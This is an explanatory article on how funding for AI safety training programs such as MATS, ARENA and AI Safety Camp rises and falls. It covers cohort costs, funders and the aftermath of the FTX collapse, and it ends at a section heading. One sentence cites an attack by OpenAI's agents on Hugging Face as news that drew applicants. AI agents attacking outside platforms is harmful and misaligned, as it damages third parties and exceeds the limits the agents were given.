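# Boom-and-bust funding in AI safety training and fellowship programs

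## What are AI safety training programs, and who pays for them?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or systems that pursue goals nobody intended. People who want to work in the field mostly start with training programs (courses, camps and fellowships) that last from a weekend to several months. Nonprofits run most of these programs, and grants and donations pay for them, usually for one or two cohorts, or groups of participants, at a time. Since 2022 this funding has risen and fallen sharply, and programs have grown, shrunk and come close to closing along with it.

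Newcomers enter the field through training programs because no standard degree leads into it. Universities can teach machine learning, mathematics or public policy, but they can seldom offer supervised practice on AI safety problems because so few people can supervise it. In a review of its winter 2023–24 program, MATS, a large research fellowship based in Berkeley, estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers, and considered mentors' time its tightest limit.

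Introductory online courses reach many more people but stop well short of research. In *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, Nelson Gardner-Challis and Ruben Castaing argue that these courses cannot give hands-on technical training, which selective fellowships expect applicants to have had already. The two run TARA, a part-time course in Australia, and were looking for funders when they wrote this, so they had a reason to stress the gap. MATS's admissions still suggest that the gap exists. The fellowship requires no experience in AI safety and says it wants people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook", but it took only 15% of 429 applicants in winter 2023–24.

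Most of the people MATS accepted had a degree or were studying for one. In that cohort, 28% held a PhD or were working towards one, and only 3% had no college education. When MATS asked what they would otherwise have done that winter, 24% said independent research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) without a mentor, and 13% said the same research with a mentor.

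### The main kinds of program

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp, a short, intensive course that focuses on technical skills rather than original research. Its second edition, in 2023, took six weeks. According to ARENA, participants studied the fundamentals of neural networks, then transformers (the design behind today's language models), interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained network), reinforcement learning and training at scale, and finished with a project of their own. More recent editions last four or five weeks. ARENA pays for travel and lodging but offers no stipend, the living allowance that fellowships usually provide. TARA teaches much of the same curriculum on 14 Saturdays, for people who cannot leave a job or family for a month.

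Participants in a mentored fellowship such as MATS are paid to do research full time. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* describes a 12-week program in Berkeley or London, at 40 hours a week. Each fellow joins a "stream" led by one or more mentors, who are established researchers and choose their own participants. Fellows meet with a mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager on MATS's staff, who helps clear obstacles and keep the project moving. They write a research plan midway through the program and present their results at the end. Those with a strong project and a mentor's endorsement can apply to stay for another six or twelve months.

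AI Safety Camp is much less disruptive, because it runs online and participants can fit it around a job or a degree. It lasts three months (January to April for the eleventh edition, in 2026). Each project has a research lead, who need not be an established researcher. The lead proposes the project, picks a team and works alongside them. SPAR is also part-time and remote, but seems to require more experience from its leads. Tristan Williams, who led a team at AI Safety Camp, wrote on the camp's 2025 fundraising page that he probably lacked the experience to lead one at SPAR.

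Apart Research offers an even smaller first step through hackathons, where teams spend a few days attempting a small research problem. Promising teams can continue into longer supervised work.

People entering AI policy have separate programs, such as the seasonal fellowships at GovAI, a research organisation that studies how governments and institutions should handle AI. Each fellow carries out one governance project under a supervisor. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes fellows from a variety of professions and disciplines who worked from June to August. For the summer 2025 fellowship in London, the listings site Opportunity Desk (2024) listed a stipend of £11,000 plus help with travel. The London fellows spent the first week or two choosing a topic.

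Many people attend more than one of these programs. Some AI Safety Camp participants later attend MATS, and TARA's organisers want to prepare people for MATS, so some of the expensive programs' applicants come from the cheap ones.

### What a cohort costs

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, a three-month residential program held in Cape Town in early 2026, published an unusually full budget. Its organisers put the cost at about $20,500 per fellow and listed each budget item as a percentage. The dollar amounts below are calculated from those percentages.

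| Budget line | Share | Approximate cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 |
| Accommodation | 10% | $2,050 |
| Research managers' salaries | 9% | $1,850 |
| Fiscal sponsorship (a fee to the body that holds the money) | 8% | $1,640 |
| Buffer | 6% | $1,230 |
| Travel | 5% | $1,030 |
| Meals | 4% | $820 |
| Other operations | 4% | $820 |
| Retreat | 3% | $620 |
| Compute | 2% | $410 |
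| Office space | 2% | $410 |
| Memorabilia | 1% | $210 |

Nearly half the money goes directly to the fellow, and about another fifth pays for housing, food and travel. The 9% for staff covers only research managers. The host organisation, AI Safety South Africa, had a separate grant of $117,000 for general support, which presumably paid some of the people who ran the program. The budget includes nothing for mentors, who came from places such as Google DeepMind, MIT and Oxford and in effect donated their time.

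Compute, the rented processing power used to run experiments, can be a far larger expense than it was in Cape Town. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers a stipend of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 total, plus housing, travel, office space and weekday meals. Fellows on technical tracks also get up to $16,000 of compute a month. A fellow who used the whole allowance would use more than $40,000 of compute, over twice the stipend. Two cohorts earlier, in summer 2026, MATS budgeted $12,000 of compute for the entire program.

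On a fixed budget, the more a program pays each participant, the fewer it can admit. Before its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS surveyed its alumni, found that many would have come for less, and cut the stipend from the previous cohort's $40 an hour to $30. MATS estimated that the savings paid for about 18 of the 63 people it admitted.

The cost figures for MATS as a whole measure different things. In 2023 MATS gave the cost of one scholar as about $35,000, excluding staff time. In late 2025 its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, gave $40,800 as the marginal cost, which is the cost of adding one more fellow to a cohort that is already going ahead. Marginal cost tends to be lower than average cost because the program has to pay its teachers and organisers anyway. For example, TARA's first cohort of 21, which had volunteer organisers and free rooms, cost AU$899 per person, but TARA put the cost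 of one more participant at AU$382. Kidd's figure should therefore be compared with the $22,400 that MATS reported for each extra scholar in winter 2023–24. By that measure, the cost rose by about 80% in two years. The main phase grew from roughly ten weeks to twelve over the same period, which explains only part of the increase.

The foundation then called Open Philanthropy granted ARENA £245,895 in 2024, according to its *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024). ARENA counted 33 in-person participants in its fourth edition. If the grant paid for that edition and nothing else, each place cost roughly £7,500.

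AI Safety Camp costs far less than any residential fellowship. It offers stipends of $1,500 to research leads and $1,000 to team members, plus 9% for administration, but only to people who say the money would help their work. In its 2025 appeal, it asked for $300,000 to run 40 projects with stipends for more than 150 people, or about $2,000 per person. Without stipends, it could have paid three organisers to host 35 projects with $70,000 in donations and about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, or about $700 per participant if teams were the same size.

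One former participant in both programs guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS, though he said he had done no research. His guess matches the budgets when the camp pays no stipends, since MATS's $35,000 is 50 times the camp's $700. When the camp pays stipends, the ratio falls to between 17 and 20. MATS's larger budget also pays for full-time work, housing and an established mentor, so neither ratio is enough to judge which program uses its money better.

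### Who pays, and how

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its staff assess a program and recommend a grant, often for a stated purpose or period. Grants to the same recipient can differ widely in size. ARENA once received $18,800 from Open Philanthropy; its 2025 grant was £845,790, a little over $1 million, according to the copy of the record in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Grants also differ in what they cover. One grant to MATS, of $660,000, supported the research projects of a single cohort, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research*. Another paid for 12 months of runway, the time an organisation can operate on the money it has, but MATS noted that it did not cover running another cohort, so MATS still had to find money for participants.

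The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money in periodic rounds on the advice of recommenders, and individual "speculation grantors" can award smaller amounts. AI Safety Camp received $30,000 from speculation grantors for its tenth edition but no main grant. According to the camp, SFF's feedback on the project was favorable and attributed the decision to a crowded round of about 100 applicants. SFF also matches donations from others, so the amount it gives this way depends on how much a program can raise elsewhere. For the camp's twelfth edition, it offered a dollar for every dollar raised by 31 March 2026, up to $90,000, according to Remmelt Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*.

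The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations and makes small grants, many of them to individuals. It matters most when a participant wants to continue after a program ends. It has given the camp's alumni teams between $3,000 and $125,000 at a time. In 2024, MATS scholars applied to the LTFF or Open Philanthropy for funding to stay on, and MATS treated getting a grant as outside evidence of a project's quality when deciding whom to keep. MATS now arranges the extension funding itself.

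Manifund is a website where projects publicly raise donations. Each project sets a minimum, and Manifund returns the pledges if they fall short of it. AI Safety Camp's minimum for its twelfth camp was $20,000. During an earlier appeal, it had $7,000 in pledges that would have gone back to the donors unless another $21,000 arrived. Established programs can also use the site to enlarge a cohort, as MATS did when Manifund's donors paid for about 11 extra scholars. Manifund also gives individual experts budgets to spend as they see fit, a practice called regranting. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, 13 of these experts gave away $2 million in 2025.

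The FTX Future Fund gave out money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX during 2022 and ended when the exchange collapsed that November. AI Safety Camp was among the programs that had received FTX money.

AI companies contribute money, mentors and computing power. Some run their own fellowships. An unofficial copy of the *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* page lists a stipend of $3,850 a week, more than double what MATS pays. The technology company AE Studio works with a foundation on a remote fellowship that pays $12,000 for eight weeks, according to AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026*. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentor at MATS. The cloud provider Lambda gave computing power to a fellowship in Cape Town, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

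Government money can support an organization that runs a training program without paying for the program itself. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute awarded AI Safety South Africa $134,000 for research on how to test AI systems, which is separate from its fellowship.

A single cohort may depend on several of these funders at once. While the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship was still raising money, it had $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a pledge of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The pledge was conditional on the fellowship raising another $35,000, although the organisers expected the foundation to waive that condition. Together these would pay for six fellows at $20,500 each. The organisers wanted 12 to 15, and called the small cohort their most urgent risk because fellows learn from one another and would have few peers in a group of six.

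### What "boom" and "bust" mean

A boom is a period when funders as a group make more money available to these programs, so that the programs can add places, cohorts or staff. A bust is a period when that money shrinks or stops. Both terms refer only to funding, so public interest in AI safety can rise during a bust.

AI Safety Camp's tenth edition drew 405 applications for 32 projects, 65% more applications and 19% more projects than the previous edition. The organisers reported these numbers in an appeal, where they described funding as tight everywhere and wrote that they could not continue without private donors. MATS had 1,220 applicants for summer 2024 at a time when it expected less money than its ideal program needed. In Cape Town, more than 1,000 people applied when the organisers had funds for six.

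Trouble at one program does not by itself amount to a bust. Funders may have lost confidence in that program, or changed their minds about its kind of work, while spending more on others.

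## Why does the money for these programs come and go?

A program that pays for each cohort with a new grant has to raise money again once or twice a year, usually before it knows how the current cohort will turn out. According to Kidd, MATS was asking for donations towards its June 2025 cohort before the previous one began in January. Open Philanthropy made three grants worth $1,240,840 for MATS's fourth cohort alone, so MATS needed new money for the fifth.

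After a small first grant to ARENA, Open Philanthropy gave it $223,569 through one host organisation, $146,165 through a second and, separately, £100,000. The 2025 grant was £817,200 (*Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2025*, 2025), more than three times the previous year's. ARENA mostly gained from these changes, but its organisers could hardly have predicted the next grant from the last one.

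### Few donors, with linked decisions

When a large funder leaves, the programs it supported apply to the funders that remain. In November 2022, as the FTX money was disappearing, Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, said the organization would have more projects to choose between, so it would have to raise its funding bar, the expected value a project must reach to be funded. It would reject some projects it would once have funded and might give others less. A program that had never received FTX money could therefore lose funding because of FTX's collapse.

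Applying to several funders protects a program less than it seems to, because the same people fund many of them. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has long been SFF's main funder. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Tallinn put $34.1 million into SFF's main round that year and Moskovitz $29.0 million. They were also the largest named donors when Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making platform modelled on SFF, announced its first round. These three funders evaluate applications separately, but most of their money comes from two fortunes.

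The number of donors is growing slowly. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, more than double the previous year's amount, though that figure covers all its causes, not just AI safety. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

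### Donors' wealth and beliefs

Much of this wealth is in technology shares and cryptocurrency. Karnofsky gave the fall in Meta's share price as another reason to raise the bar. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* says that a stock market decline reduced the funder's available assets and led it to change plans halfway through 2022. The higher bar described there applied to global health. Total grants still rose that year, from roughly $400 million to over $650 million, so falling wealth can make a funder choosier before its total spending falls.

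Tallinn explicitly tied his giving to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. In 2020 he pledged that each year for five years he would give away at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year. The lowest price in 2021 was $718.11, which set a minimum of $14.4 million, and he reported giving $22 million (*Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*). In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, which set a minimum of $42 million, and he reported giving $51 million (Tallinn 2025, *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*). His minimum nearly tripled in three years because ether became more expensive. He gave more than the minimum in both years, so the price didn't determine the whole amount.

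Future money may depend on even fewer assets. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forecast, counts only two sources of new funding: the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. In its main scenario, the money available from both jumps in 2028. The forecast also treats the two as correlated. If investors lost confidence in AI companies, both would probably shrink together.

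Funders also spend more or less as their beliefs change. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) attributes the funder's current expansion partly to a growing belief that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years. Coefficient Giving also expects other donors to give much more money, and wants organisations to be large enough to use it when it comes.

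### Donations that depend on other donations

A crowdfunding campaign with a minimum can lose all its pledges over a small shortfall. AI Safety Camp's minimum was $20,000, so pledges of $19,000 would have brought it nothing. The rule protects donors from paying for a camp that cannot afford to run.

Matching offers have a similar but more gradual effect. For every dollar the camp fell short of the limit on SFF's matching offer, it lost both that dollar and a matching dollar from SFF. Tallinn introduced matching pledges as an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". He also offered Lightcone Commons $10 million of his own if other funders gave $10 million. Such conditions encourage others to donate, but when one donor withdraws, a program can lose another donor's money too.

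### Applications keep rising

Competition for grants increases when money is short, because programs that lose one funder apply to others. It also increases as the field grows. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy said it was raising its bar for grants partly because more people were working on humanity's long-term future, including on AI safety. Even in 2026, when far more money was available, a $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 applications, or about 6%.

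News about AI can attract applicants to the programs as easily in a lean year as in a well-funded one. Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR, reported in 2026 that applications had risen from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Many applicants mentioned recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. Kairos thought that much of the increase came from weaker applications, though the number of strong ones had also grown. This surge happened while funding was plentiful. In a lean year, a program would have more applications to read and no extra money to pay the readers.

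### A program's calendar

Programs have to make commitments to mentors, landlords and participants on dates that seldom match funders' timetables. The table below illustrates this with a hypothetical 12-week fellowship that starts on 1 June 2027. It assumes that Coefficient Giving and SFF keep to their 2026 timetables, as Manifund lists them.

| Date | What the program does | Where its funding stands |
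|---|---|---|
| Mid-December | Signs mentors and opens applications | Applies to Coefficient Giving, which promises a decision within three months |
| January | Books housing and offices | Waits for Coefficient Giving |
| Mid-March | Makes offers to participants | Should hear from Coefficient Giving |
| 22 April | Helps participants with travel and visas | SFF closes its main round |
| 1 June | Starts the cohort | Waits for SFF |
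| 24 August | Ends the cohort | Still waits for SFF |
| 30 September | Prepares the next cohort | SFF publishes its recommendations |

An SFF grant from this round would arrive too late for the summer cohort. The program could have used the previous round, whose results came out eight months before the cohort's start date. But it would have had to apply by April 2026, more than 13 months before that date and before the previous summer's cohort had begun.

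The size of an SFF round is also hard to predict. SFF estimated that its main 2026 round would give out $14 million to $28 million, then recommended $63.1 million. The chief executive of the organisation that runs the process acknowledged delays and said some applicants recommended by evaluators did not get funding. Lightcone Commons expected to make recommendations for its first round around 23 October. It had published no results by 1 November, though at least one applicant had announced a grant.

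Some funders can act faster. SFF's speculation grantors, about 40 people with budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, can approve grants between rounds. Manifund can pay out within days. Coefficient Giving says it has shortened its investigations, and it approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. That grant was for a new research institute, though, and may not be typical.

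If the money has not arrived when offers are due, organisers can admit only the people they can already afford, or delay the offers and risk losing applicants to other programs. They can also make all the offers and hope the grant comes through, but then participants share the risk that it won't.

### Why a 30% cut can halve a cohort

When a program has fixed costs, a change in its funding causes a proportionally larger change in the number of participants. Consider another illustrative program, with a budget of $3.0 million a year. It spends $1.2 million on staff, offices and other costs that don't depend on cohort size. The remaining $1.8 million pays for 75 participants at a marginal cost of $24,000 each.

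If funders cut the budget by 30%, to $2.1 million, the fixed costs are still $1.2 million. That leaves $900,000, enough for 37 people, half as many as before.

The size of this effect depends on the ratio of average cost to marginal cost:

percentage fall in places = percentage cut in budget × (average cost ÷ marginal cost)

The illustrative program's average cost is $40,000 per participant, so the ratio is about 1.67 and a 30% cut removes 50% of the places. For TARA's first cohort, the two costs were AU$899 and AU$382, so the ratio was about 2.35. If TARA could not reduce its fixed costs, a 30% cut would have shrunk the cohort from 21 people to 6. Conversely, 30% more money would let the illustrative program train 112 people, if it could find the mentors and its staff could handle the extra work.

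A program can train more people in a lean year by cutting its fixed costs. Reducing them by 30% as well, to $840,000, would let it train 52 people that year, 15 more than if it had kept all its staff. If the full budget returns the next year, the program will have enough money for 90 participants, because it has fewer salaries to pay, but not enough staff to look after them. If the remaining staff can handle only 52 until the program has hired and trained replacements, it trains 104 people over the two years. A program that kept its staff would have trained 37 and then 75, or 112 in total.

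If the shortage lasts two years, the result is reversed. Over those two years and the first year of recovery, the program that cut its staff trains 156 people and the one that kept them trains 149. The better choice therefore depends on how long the shortage lasts, which organisers can't know when they have to decide.

### How much money there is

No complete count of AI safety philanthropy exists. The most consistent recent figures are Coefficient Giving's own, for its work on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (which includes training programs). Manifund reports yearly totals for SFF and estimates for a wider group of funders. The last column adds up those estimates.

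| Year | Coefficient Giving | SFF | Funders in Manifund's table, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | not given | $33 million | not given |
| 2024 | $168 million | $41 million | not given |
| 2025 | $351 million | $35 million | about $566 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | $64 million | about $1.85 billion expected |

The combined figures are rough. They include some money twice, as when Coefficient Giving funds another grant-maker, and the 2025 figure uses a broader total, $409 million, for Coefficient Giving. The 2026 figure includes $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. None of the columns separates training from research, so a program's funding can fall while the totals rise. In 2025, SFF's total fell while Coefficient Giving's doubled.

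Public databases can also suggest a bust that never happened, because funders publish many grants late or not at all. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) first reported a steady decline since 2022 in grants from effective altruism, the charitable movement that provides much of AI safety's funding. That conclusion was withdrawn after readers pointed out unpublished grants and missing funders. Manifund has since built a much larger database, which covers $2.8 billion in AI safety grants going back to 2003, according to *Announcing Trace*. Some entries are Manifund's best guesses for funders that do not report their donations, so the database is more reliable for seeing who has funded whom than for measuring small changes from year to year.

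Multi-year grants also distort the totals, because a funder may record the full amount in the first year even though the recipient spends it over several. In 2026, Coefficient Giving granted Kairos $50 million for two years. It also committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

These three grants total about $188 million. If Coefficient Giving records them all in 2026, the full amount counts toward that year's total and none toward the next year's. But if the recipients spend the money evenly, they will spend about $83 million in each of the first two years. Coefficient Giving's commitments could therefore fall sharply in 2027 without any of the three recipients having less to spend.

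## What happened to training programs when the FTX money disappeared?

The FTX Future Fund lasted less than nine months. It opened in late February 2022 and announced plans to give away at least $100 million that year, and in principle up to $1 billion. Most of the money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its update that month. AI projects received $20 million of that, less than either biological risks or effective altruism. By September the fund put its total at $160 million.

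### What FTX paid for

The fund made most of its early grants through regrantors, more than 100 people with budgets between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. It usually approved their choices within 72 hours. By mid-June they had made 168 grants. More than 30 of these helped individuals build skills or change careers, and more than 20 gave university students $3,000 to $20,000 for a summer of research or study, mostly in AI safety. Some of the money therefore went straight to newcomers rather than through training programs.

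Training programs received surprisingly little money. The table shows the six grants on the fund's public list that most clearly paid for training or for organizations that provide it.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $5,000,000 | Scholarships and a summer program for high school students | Received $2 million from Open Philanthropy for 2023 |
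| ML Safety Scholars | $490,000 | A nine-week summer course for up to 100 students | Finished its 2022 course before the collapse |
| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Part of two directors' salaries and the costs of a physical camp | Continued |
| AI Safety Support | $200,000 | Coaching, events and research training | Received an Open Philanthropy grant for MATS's fourth cohort |
| Apart Research | $95,000 | Setting up the organization | Continued |
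| AI summer residency | $60,000 | Six weeks in Berkeley on AI safety | Had funding for one summer only |

Atlas accounts for most of this money, and its program covered much more than AI. The other five grants add up to $1,135,000, less than 1% of what the fund had given out by June. The list leaves out grants the fund had not made public by that summer, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Still, a small grant could pay for a lot of teaching. If ML Safety Scholars filled all 100 places, it cost $4,900 per student, about a seventh of what MATS spent per scholar.

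Other funders were expanding training at the same time. In its *December 2021* round, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $305,000 to PIBBSS, a new summer fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI alignment. *April 2023*, the fund's report on its recent grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists a June 2022 grant of $316,000 to SERI MATS, as MATS was then called. Together, the two grants came to more than half of what FTX gave the five smaller recipients in the table.

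### November 2022

The Future Fund's staff resigned in an open letter on 10 November 2022. They warned about "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarizing a Reuters report, dates the announcement of the resignations to 11 November as well.

Grantees still waiting for their money did not get it from FTX. Those who had already been paid risked having to return the money, because the bankruptcy estate might demand it back for FTX's creditors. A program that spent its grant on stipends could later be asked to repay money it no longer had. If it kept the grant in the bank, it had to pay for the next cohort some other way. AI Safety Camp, for example, froze $255,000.

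The American Bankruptcy Institute noted that some grantees tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. They may have had moral as well as legal reasons. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year after the collapse. A grantee could reasonably conclude that the money belonged to those customers, whether or not a court ordered its return.

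Open Philanthropy soon invited applications from people and organizations that had lost FTX funding, provided they worked on AI risk, biological risks or building the effective altruism community. Grantees who had received FTX money but wanted to set it aside for creditors could apply too. Applicants could reuse the proposals they had sent to FTX, and Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner for urgent deadlines.

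Open Philanthropy planned to judge applications submitted through the call by the same standard as its other grants, and warned that it might reject a sizeable share of them. It also planned to consider the value of stability after such a sudden loss. That could help a program whose next cohort was starting soon, but only if Open Philanthropy already thought the program was worth funding.

After FTX collapsed, some people wanted Open Philanthropy to promise to cover any grant money that grantees had to return through clawbacks. This might have been cheaper than replacing the grants, since the estate might never demand the money, and it would have let programs spend what they already had. Open Philanthropy declined to offer such a guarantee. It could have made clawbacks more likely, because an estate has more reason to sue a grantee who can pay.

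### A higher bar at Open Philanthropy

In the same month, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its "longtermist" areas, which concern humanity's long-term future, while it decided how far to raise its funding bar. It still made some urgent grants that it expected to meet the new bar. The pause ended around the turn of the year, according to Karnofsky's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (30 January 2023).

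To set the new bar, the staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants that Open Philanthropy had made over the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders. They sorted the grants into tiers and compared the cost of funding each tier with what Open Philanthropy could afford if it spent down its capital over 20 to 50 years. They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and to fund the fifth only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

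By value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's past grants fell into the top four tiers and about 70% into the top five. Karnofsky gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate of how much would still qualify under the new bar. He nevertheless expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. For example, if Open Philanthropy had spent $100 million under the old bar, it would have repeated about $55 million of those grants under the new one and could have spent the other $45 million on projects it had not funded before, including some that FTX had supported.

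Open Philanthropy's approach probably favored a program's existing work over its expansion. Its staff sometimes ranked the first $1 million of a grant well above the next $1 million, so a fellowship might keep its core funding but lose the money for extra places. Open Philanthropy might also fund the next cohort of a program in the fifth tier, but it was reluctant to imply any long-term commitment because it might raise its bar for funding again.

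MATS was among the programs that kept Open Philanthropy's support. Open Philanthropy funded the MATS program's third cohort in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, and later its fourth, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0*.

### The shortage reaches the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF was an obvious place for individuals to turn, because it made the same kind of small grants as FTX's regrantors had. Bergal and colleagues reported that it received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. The collapse can explain only the last part of this increase, because applications nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022, and most of 2022 had passed before FTX failed. The boom had probably encouraged more people to look for grants.

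The LTFF raised its bar at the end of 2022. Judging by its own ratings, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year under the new bar. By July 2023 it had also put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that did pass. The same treatment would have delayed about 29% of the earlier grants, leaving only about 43% paid on time. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, expected it to make several of the delayed grants once it had raised more money. But a late grant is of limited use to someone who needs an answer before giving up a job or starting a course.

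Like Open Philanthropy, the LTFF raised its bar without reducing its spending. It paid out about $12.2 million between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of roughly $760,000 a month, and in the spring of 2023 it was spending about $1 million a month. Its reserves on 3 July were $992,871, enough for about one month without new donations.

The shortage also made one of its managers, Oliver Habryka, reconsider how much to pay people. He had been setting stipends about 30% below what recipients could earn in industry. Lower stipends would let the fund support more people and cope better with a sudden loss of money, but some talented applicants would take other jobs. Habryka was unsure which mattered more. He thought growing public concern about AI might attract new donors, or enough new talent to push wages down.

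### Matching replaces guaranteed money

Open Philanthropy had provided around 40% to 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. In 2023 it stopped guaranteeing a fixed amount and instead offered, for six months, to give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million each for the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism groups and projects. At the end of August, Linch and calebp (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, asked the public for $4.4 million, with $2.7 million for the LTFF and $1.7 million for the EA Infrastructure Fund. The writers, Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh, both worked for EA Funds, the organization both funds belong to, so this was an appeal as well as an account of the shortage.

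The LTFF wanted to spend $6.2 million over six months, with $6 million going to grants and $200,000 to running costs. If donors kept giving at their recent rate, they would contribute about $700,000, which Open Philanthropy's match would raise to $2.1 million, leaving a gap of $4.1 million. Donors could close that gap with another $2 million, because Open Philanthropy would add $2.1 million before reaching its matching limit.

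Without those extra donations, the LTFF would have had about a third of what it wanted to spend. But matching gave donors a better reason to contribute, because under the old system Open Philanthropy might have given the LTFF a dollar less for each extra dollar from the public.

FTX's collapse was only partly to blame for this shortage. Linch and calebp attributed much of the fall in donations to the collapse and the funding gaps it left at other organizations, but they also cited losses on technology shares and cryptocurrency. The move to matching had other causes, as EA Funds wanted more independence and Open Philanthropy wanted to separate the two organizations, partly to protect their reputations. Michael St Jules, commenting on the appeal, guessed that the LTFF might also have fallen below Open Philanthropy's new funding bar.

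People also disagreed about how urgently the funds needed money. Some of the applicants waiting for grants were SERI MATS graduates who wanted to continue their research. Parikh guessed that $100 in August was worth as much to the funds as $140 three months later. Another commenter, Tyler Maule, found this implausible. Many of the waiting grants were stipends for six to twelve months, so he suggested paying half at once and the rest when larger donors arrived. Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the LTFF, replied that the extra money would support additional projects rather than make the same grants larger. He also thought that promising people delayed payments would cause many problems.

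By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching. Zhang no longer considered the LTFF or the EA Infrastructure Fund very short of money for the next six months. The LTFF could now spend about $550,000 a month, a little over half its target of $1 million. The EA Infrastructure Fund could spend about $250,000 a month against a target of $800,000.

### Which programs closed?

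It is hard to find a training program that clearly closed because FTX failed. Four of the six recipients in the table continued or found money elsewhere. Atlas had support from both FTX and Open Philanthropy, which gave it three grants totaling $8.8 million. ML Safety Scholars and the Berkeley residency had FTX money for the summer of 2022, so the collapse in November could have prevented a second round but not interrupted the first. One would need to know that the organizers wanted to hold a second round and could not pay for it before blaming its absence on the lack of money.

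It is unclear whether FTX's collapse contributed to the end of Redwood Research's courses. Redwood ran machine learning bootcamps in 2022 and a program on interpretability research the following winter, then stopped offering them. The Future Fund's public list contains no grant to Redwood, so losing FTX money is not an obvious cause. Tighter funding from other sources may have contributed, but Redwood is mainly a research lab and could have stopped teaching to give its staff more time for research. The timing fits either explanation. People who wanted a technical bootcamp in 2023 could still apply to ARENA.

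Programs that never opened are even harder to count. The Future Fund had set aside more than $100 million for its regrantors to use by autumn 2022, and they had used about $31 million by mid-June. The Future Fund then expected to continue regranting in some form after the trial program ended. Some of that money would probably have funded new courses and people entering AI safety in 2023, but nobody can say how many.

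## Why has AI Safety Camp come close to closing so often?

When AI Safety Camp began in 2018, most people its founders consulted told them that AI safety did not need training programs, according to Lucius Bushnaq, a former participant who later donated to the camp. Its income was uneven even before FTX. In 2021, after two editions on very small budgets, it received $85,000 from the LTFF and $35,000 from another funder. By July 2022 it had received about $600,000, according to *AI Safety Camp*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum: $290,000 from the FTX Future Fund, $180,000 from EA Funds, and $130,000 from SFF.

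FTX had therefore supplied nearly half the money. In early 2023, with $255,000 frozen in case of a clawback, the camp asked Open Philanthropy to replace the grant, but Open Philanthropy declined. That June the organizers froze a year's salary for three staff. At the $7,000 a month per person they later budgeted, those salaries would total $252,000, so the salary money was probably the frozen FTX grant.

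The operations coordinator had to leave. The other two organizers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, ran the ninth edition in early 2024 as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from SFF, but they could spend it only on participants' stipends.

### An appeal every winter

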